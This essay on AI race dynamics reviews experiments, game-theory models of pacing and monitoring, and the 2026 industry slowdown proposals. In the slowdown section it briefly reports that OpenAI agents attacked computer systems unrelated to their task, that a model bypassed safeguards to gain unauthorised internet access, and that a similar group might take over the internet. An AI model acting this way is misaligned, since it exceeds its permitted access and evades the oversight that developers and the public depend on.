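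Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, which the two companies shared if they tied.

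The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of its choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time in the 60 per cent version would have a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

In the experiment, only the winner can suffer a setback, and it does not hurt the loser, whereas in Polborn's model a careful competitor dies along with a reckless one. The experiment therefore tests how strongly a race pushes people to take risks, but not how they behave when a rival's carelessness can ruin them too. Shared risk might make players more cautious, because someone who has fallen behind would still have something to lose. It might also make them less cautious once a rival has chosen Unsafe, because their own restraint would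 no longer protect them.

Even when the risk is private, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent version, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

The final analysis covered 338 people. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The results supported neither Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, nor their prediction that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

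They added the 10 per cent version later, with participants from a different mix of countries. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The effect of the maximum risk is therefore uncertain.

Players seemed to respond to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In a second analysis, which allowed for such differences between pairs, the ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

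The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

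### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often six of the models and the human participants chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
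| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and did so 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time at every risk level. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people varied far more than copies of any one model.

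A short description of the company's executive could matter more than the rules of the race. When Pham and colleagues changed this description from very cautious to very willing to take risks, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, were almost unrelated to their choices. The rates in the table therefore describe how the models responded to one set of instructions, and may be a poor guide to how they would act as real agents for a developer.

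It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better.

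Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of players grew. The results are not enough to settle the dispute about the number of competitors, because the payoffs also changed with group size. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned about 0.33 points a round in a group of three but lost 0.2 points a round in a group of five. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and no matching two-player races. The risk was again private, so adding rivals did not expose a careful player to more of their mistakes.

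## Pacing a race over time

In a one-shot race such as Polborn's, a competitor that shows less restraint improves its odds before anyone can respond. If competitors can watch one another and change speed at any time, the advantage may last only until the others notice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this second kind of race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a joint slowdown, and asked whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

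### A moving safety line

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (top speed). A firm at top speed gains one unit of capability a year. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. Safety research and institutions can cope with capability up to a certain level, the safety line, which rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the line rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at top speed.

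There is no danger while the frontier is on or below the line. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or chance of disaster per year, may be constant or may rise with the frontier's distance above the line. During a pause, the existing technology remains dangerous until safety catches up with it.

Only the frontier creates risk, so the firm with the lowest restraint sets the danger for both. Before a disaster, each firm's yearly profit is

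e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Each extra unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by a proportion of roughly α, and each extra unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a proportion of roughly β. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development has no direct cost.

### The racing and pacing strategies

The racing strategy is to move at speed 1 in every situation. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are.

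| Position | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|
| Tied below the safety line | Both race up to the line |
| Tied on the line | Both move at speed g and stay on it |
| Tied a little above the line | Both pause until the line reaches them, then move at speed g |
| Tied far above the line | Both race |
| One firm ahead | The follower races, and the leader makes its best response |

The follower always races because catching up raises its profits and adds no risk, since it doesn't move the frontier. If the follower slowed down, the leader would also be less willing to wait, because a wider gap takes longer to close.

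A leader on the safety line can race ahead, with the follower racing behind it and both facing the risk from then on, or it can move at speed g until the follower catches up, after which both stay on the line. By waiting, the leader gives up its lead in return for a safe future, which is worthwhile only if the follower is close enough behind. A leader slightly above the line faces the same choice, except that waiting means pausing. If the hazard rises with distance, the leader may do best to race a little further before pausing.

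### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose g is 0.5, the firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and profits grow by 4 per cent a year when both firms race. On the safety line, both firms move at half speed and their profits grow by 2 per cent. The value of pacing, as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, is then

1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5.

If both firms race from the line and the hazard is constant, their profits grow by 4 per cent but may end at any time. At a hazard of 1 per cent, racing is worth

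1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.04 + 0.01) = 14.3,

and at 3 per cent it is worth 11.1. The two outcomes are equal at 2 per cent, because racing adds two percentage points to growth and the hazard takes two away.

At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, both firms earn more by racing, even though racing makes a disaster certain eventually, after 100 years on average. The calculation counts only the profits that the disaster would destroy. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to others would be easier to persuade to pace.

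These figures compare two outcomes in which both firms do the same thing, so they do not show what either firm would do if it expected the other to race. That depends on α and β separately. In the rest of this example, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, which gives the same joint growth of 4 per cent.

### Three regions

| Hazard above the line | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
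|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

The lower boundary is (1 − g) × (α − β), or 2 per cent. Below it, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races from a tie on the line gets at least the joint racing value whatever its rival does. The rival cannot move faster than top speed or push the frontier any higher. Above the boundary, sprinting no longer benefits a firm. The rival races as soon as it falls behind, so the sprinter gains no lasting lead and gets a value closer to 11.1 instead of 12.5.

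The upper boundary is (1 − g) × α, or 5 per cent. It applies to a leader on the safety line whose rival will race whatever happens. The leader's profits grow by 4 per cent a year if it races too, but shrink by 1 per cent a year if it paces, because the rival is then gaining on it. Pacing lowers growth by five percentage points and removes the hazard for as long as the lead lasts. When the hazard is above 5 per cent, the leader prefers to pace for a while, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

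"Pacing only" applies to these two strategies, under a test that requires each firm's plan to be its best choice in every position the firms could reach. Two tied firms that are already racing may keep racing, because if one slows alone, the other keeps raising the frontier, so the risk is unchanged and the slower firm earns less.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 2 per cent. Firms facing a hazard of 1 per cent could then sustain pacing, and at 3 per cent only pacing would remain. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the boundaries.

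However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, provided the hazard starts at zero on the line and rises steadily above it at a low enough rate.

Firms that start above the line may also be unwilling to wait for it to reach them. At a hazard of 3 per cent, two tied firms in the example would pause for up to about 2.6 years. If safety took longer than that to reach them, they would earn more by racing for ever. Starting to pace early therefore matters, because the same firms with the same hazard might refuse to pace a few years later.

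### Two equilibria and the weakest-link game

The middle region resembles a stag hunt because both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Suppose the hazard is 3 per cent and a leader on the safety line is one unit ahead. If the leader paces, its rival catches up in two years. The table shows the value of each choice to the leader.

| Leader's choice | Rival will pace after catching up | Rival will race for ever |
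|---|---|---|
| Pace until the rival catches up | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| Race at once | 11.1 | 11.1 |

In the second column, the leader resumes racing when the rival draws level. Pacing is the better choice if the leader thinks there is at least a 36 per cent chance that its rival will pace too. Reassurance could be enough here, as it could for the stag hunters. Below the lower boundary, reassurance would not help, because both firms would earn more by racing even if each trusted the other completely.

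A race between firms only partly resembles the laboratory weakest-link game, in which players cannot change their effort until the next round. If two tied firms can see each other, either can try to pace and lose almost nothing, because it can follow at once if its rival races on. Continuous observation should therefore make the better equilibrium easier to reach.

*Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2011) supports this for groups in which every player can watch all the others' choices in real time. In its experiment, almost all such groups reached the best equilibrium. When players were arranged in a circle and each saw only the two neighbours' choices, groups did no better than those without any real-time view. Deck and Nikiforakis attribute the failure to players' uncertainty about how to interpret their neighbours' choices. This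 problem cannot arise between two companies, but it could among five if each has good information about only one or two of the others.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent with a fixed lag. A firm's new capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag. A firm that secretly speeds up from the safety line can therefore race for the whole lag while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival notices, the firm leads by (1 − g) × the lag. The rival cannot close this lead, because both firms race from then on.

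With a lag of ten years and a hazard of 3 per cent, racing secretly in the example is worth 13.6, compared with 12.5 for pacing. Both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would now gain by cheating, so the delay has changed the game from something like a stag hunt to something like a prisoner's dilemma.

The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing survives, from Fudenberg and Koh's formula and the numbers of the example.

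| Hazard above the line | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 4% | 12.5 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

The lags are long because profits, discounting and hazard all move slowly in the example. If they moved ten times as fast, which may be closer to the pace of AI, the limit of 4.8 years would shrink to about six months. The lag matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing attractive.

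Once there is a lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, though under a weaker test that does not require a firm's plan to make sense in situations that never arise. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company. In this version of the model, a hidden system is harmless until its owner deploys it. If it could cause a disaster during development, inspection would also serve to detect that danger.

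Faster information does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers two firms that move at a fixed speed until they stop, and can never restart. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind for too long before its rival followed. If news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the distance that firms go, on average, past the point where fully informed firms would have stopped shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

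They then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In their illustrative example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. With time measured in years, the average delay has the following effect.

| Average delay before news of a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
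| 1 year | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| 6 months | Racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium for rational firms |

If a firm needs three years to confirm that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is so harmful that the firm may as well stop at the agreed date. If confirmation takes one year, waiting is less harmful and therefore tempting, so neither firm stops without proof. If it takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring, such as cutting the delay from three years to one, could therefore do harm if the firms trust each other very little.

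The time available for a response may also shrink during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development while the computing power in each continues to grow. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of full compliance, it would need less than six, although the capability gap is unchanged. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and the agreement fails when the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, they can sustain the pause until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, they cannot sustain a pause at all. These dates depend on assumed values for each country's gains and costs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its timing. The effect cannot occur in Fudenberg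 and Koh's model, because its firms have a fixed top speed.

### When the follower is the dangerous one

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower does no harm by racing because it is repeating steps the leader has already taken. This would not hold for a follower that understands the technology less well than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, treats this gap in understanding as the main source of danger.

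In this model, two states gain knowledge of a military technology at random intervals. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but at a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Enmity again measures how much a state minds losing, but a disaster is always worse than losing.

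If enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits. The race then becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up. If enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology has a fair chance of success, the follower risks deploying a version it barely understands. Catching up makes such a follower safer, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Leaders may respond to a reckless follower by deploying early, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

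Catching up can thus reduce danger in both models, for different reasons. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits for a tie because joint pacing starts then. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower becomes more careful because it knows more, but this benefit depends on high enmity and a capable follower. Helping a weak follower catch up could instead turn a state that was content to wait into a serious competitor.

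Their results also show that safety progress does not always help. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Just above 17 per cent, the follower may hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader may too. An improvement that took the risk from slightly above 17 per cent to slightly below it would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then deploy. A large enough improvement would outweigh this effect.

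Stafford and colleagues sometimes find several equilibria for the same conditions and report the safest, so their reported risks are best cases that assume the states manage to coordinate. The safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. Each state then holds back if and only if it expects the other to, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

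### What states know about each other

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. They extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner's care counts, by letting luck affect who wins. The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is.

Public information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the capability gap it reveals. States compete less if the gap is wide, since reducing safety would hardly change the result, but they cut safety sharply if it is narrow. When the stronger performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, a leader with a capability lead of 0.9 chooses full safety. With a lead of 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 10 per cent, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster if it wins.

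Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, this changes when decisiveness, m, reaches 6, where a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65 per cent of the time. As in the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, letting each state learn only its own capability does not make the race safer.

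In another version of the model, the loser's care matters too, so overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' levels. This is closer to the sum rule than to the minimum, and it produces free riding. With equal weights, an enmity of 0.9 and neither state knowing its capability, each chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's care mattered, unless full safety was already attractive.

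As a historical example, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles rapidly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried to launch a satellite within four months. Both cases fit the argument, but they are weak tests of it. The missile build-up was largely a contest over numbers, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race for a new technology. Neither case shows how much safety the states gave up.

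Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that openness can be dangerous is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for revealing internal progress. In the first model, states learn about capabilities once and then choose their safety levels, so they can use the information only to judge how hard to compete. In the second, firms can also use it to respond to a rival that breaks away. Inspection is more likely to help if competitors can still change what they do after seeing the results.

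### Two firms, fixed safety progress and no exit

With two firms, each knows whose behaviour to watch and whom to answer. The argument for stopping in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if each sees every stop immediately, but the paper does not extend its pacing results in the same way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that each choose a fixed share of computing power for research. Adding laboratories gives each a stronger reason to race. In a scenario with three laboratories and very high assumed risk, a slower pace that binds them all cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. If only one adopts that pace, the others slow only part of the way and the benefit is much smaller. The laboratories cannot adjust their shares later, so the model does not directly test pacing with many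 firms.

Nobody in Fudenberg and Koh's model can speed up safety. In reality, companies and governments can pay for safety research, and a higher g would widen the range in which pacing works. But each firm might free-ride on the other's spending. Firms might also disagree about where the line is, and a firm that placed it too high could cross it while believing it was pacing.

The firms also cannot leave the market, but a real company that falls far behind may run out of money or sell itself to a rival. With the numbers used here, losing its competitor could give the leader more reason to race. Two firms that race together gain 4 per cent a year, because each one's progress reduces the other's profits. A firm whose rival had stopped for good would gain 10 per cent. It would cross the safety line at any hazard below 5 per cent, whereas two firms would both prefer to pace once the hazard was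 above 2 per cent.

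## The AI slowdown proposals of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks and justified the change with a weakest-link argument. The company warned that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The warning also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

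In this warning, the fastest developer sets the pace of the frontier, whatever its protections. Developers with weak protections set the pace only if they are also the fastest, which could happen if the careful ones stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

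For some dangers, Anthropic's plans for its own models differ little from what it recommends for the whole industry. It expects to meet its industry-wide standard for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. The gap is wider for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of these kinds. For those models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, while its recommendation for the industry would probably require security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past.

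Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
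| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the second row resembles a promise to match the smallest investment in a weakest-link game. It is fairly safe to make, because it binds Anthropic only if all its close competitors are careful too. None of the promises covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, although Anthropic gave that danger as its reason for the new policy. In such a race, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" pausing.

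### From a joint pause to pacing

In early June, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published a report that discussed a joint pause. *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, but its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025.

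The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would accomplish much less. According to Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*, the company expected a pause by one laboratory to change which laboratory led, but not to start the wider deliberation the company wanted.

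In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not commit their employers to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Without that common knowledge, even companies that are willing to slow down may not do so, because they doubt that the others will.

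On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

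He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

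The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators as well. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump presented a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge.

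None of these four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Until they set those standards, each company can choose its own auditor and tests, so an outsider may struggle to tell which company has the weakest protections.

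### The delays and proposals of 30 November

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed principles for a law and announced steps that Anthropic would take without one. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

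Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and they will make up for some of the delay.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Suppose a company trains such a model every ten weeks and uses each one to speed up work on the next. A two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by at most a fifth, and by less if researchers kept working with the older model during the wait. If the cycle shrank to two weeks, the same wait could double it. A fixed wait therefore has the largest proportional effect when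 AI is speeding up its own development the most. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers, which could roughly double even a ten-week cycle.

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It could slow the frontier directly by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, or by blocking models above certain capability levels until their safeguards caught up. He prefers the second method and would have a regulator set the levels.

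OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each successive threshold. They also wanted common industry standards, so that companies that spent longer on safety would not lose out to faster rivals.

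OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It did not specify what role the government should have in its new proposal, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

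### Which rule applies to which part of safety

AI Impacts, a research group, discussed safe AI as a global public good in a 2016 essay, and Blomquist and co-authors also examined AI safety as a global public good in 2025. But safety has several parts, and the developers' efforts combine differently in each.

| Part of safety | Rule | Whose effort matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the frontier | Minimum of restraint | The fastest developer |
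| Safeguards against misuse | Minimum, among models capable of the harmful task | The developer of the least guarded such model |
| Preventing accidents | Weaker-link | The least careful developer, though the others count |
| Discovering safety methods | Close to the maximum | The best research team |
| Adopting those methods | Often close to the minimum | The last developer to adopt them |
| Verifying a slowdown | Minimum | The developer that is hardest to check |

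A person looking for help with a cyberattack will choose the least guarded model that is good enough. Suppose three models have capabilities of 4, 6 and 9, and safeguard strengths of 1, 6 and 8. For a task that requires a capability of 3, all three models will do, so the protection is 1. If the task requires 5, the protection is 6, and if it requires 8, the protection is 8. Strong safeguards on the most capable model are therefore useful until a less guarded model catches up. Security against theft follows a similar rule, because a thief who wants a frontier model will try the company with the weakest security.

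The risk of an accident depends less strictly on the least careful developer, because any developer can reduce it by taking more care. Suppose three developers have independent 1, 2 and 10 per cent chances of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 12.7 per cent. Eliminating the most careful developer's risk would lower this to 11.8 per cent, while halving the least careful developer's risk would lower it to 7.8 per cent. Most of the possible reduction in this example has to come from the least careful developer.

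Safety research is different because one team's discovery can help every developer. A company that slows its own capability work can help the whole industry by moving staff to safety research, if it publishes the results. Anthropic claims that a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. This claim is strongest for research that needs the newest models. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, careful developers may not need to be at the frontier to do useful research, at least for now.

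One team can also devise a compliance check for everyone, but it has to be applied to each developer whose progress could break the agreement, which is difficult. For example, OpenAI has suggested measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges, so an inspector could not easily use it to compare them.

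### How many developers a slowdown must include

The number depends on how much time the participants want to gain. Suppose A leads the race, with B two months behind, C five and D nine. All move at the same speed, so B will reach A's present level in two months.

| Who pauses | Most advanced developer outside the pause | Longest possible delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 months |
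| A and C | B | 2 months |
| A and B | C | 5 months |
| A, B and C | D | 9 months |
| All four | None | No limit |

If A pauses for six weeks, the frontier stands still for six weeks and A stays ahead. If A pauses for a year, B overtakes it after two months, so A loses its lead and the remaining ten months don't delay the frontier any further. A slowdown can therefore delay the frontier by no more than the lag of the most advanced developer that doesn't take part. The same limit applies if A moves at half speed instead of stopping. B then needs four months to catch up, and in that time A makes two months' progress instead of four.

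The main qualification to the argument that one company can achieve little by slowing down alone is that a delay by the leading company can slow the frontier. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay slows the frontier by the full six weeks if the nearest rival is at least that far behind, but not at all if the rival is level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work is equivalent to about twelve weeks the year before.

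Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own figures, a slowdown by every American company would therefore gain a year at best, the low end of what he hopes for.

The same limit applies to developers of models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. If the best open-weight model is three months behind the frontier, a slowdown that leaves out its developer can gain at most three months, even if every company with a closed model takes part.

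Comparing released models could understate such a lag, because a leading company may be holding back a stronger model. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos model from February to June.

An open-weight developer a short way behind the frontier is a greater problem for safeguards against misuse than for the speed of the frontier. Once people have downloaded a capable model, its developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. The model can enable harm even if it never overtakes its rivals, because it only has to be good enough for the harmful task.

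### Does the argument excuse inaction?

If nobody can reduce the risk alone, every company has a reason to wait for the others. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the June proposal as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never agree to it. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures.

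*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research centre GovAI, takes a more favourable view of the new policy. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but that the result will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

There is also evidence that one company can influence others by acting first. Eleven companies have adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead on evaluators within days. A co-developer of the original idea explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such a policy was meant to work even if its commitments were not ironclad, because a company that had published a standard would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. This pressure is much weaker if the company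 can blame a rival for its failure.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of its intentions than a conditional promise, because it does not depend on what anyone else does. But outsiders cannot confirm when pretraining would otherwise have begun. According to the Tech Trenches post, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in November. The delay is more likely to be real because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, but part of the news was already a month old. The company continued to release new models in the meantime.

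Embedded evaluators could check claims of this kind if they had enough access. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects that an unwilling company could write a risk report that met the letter of the law but revealed little.

### Who benefits from slowing down

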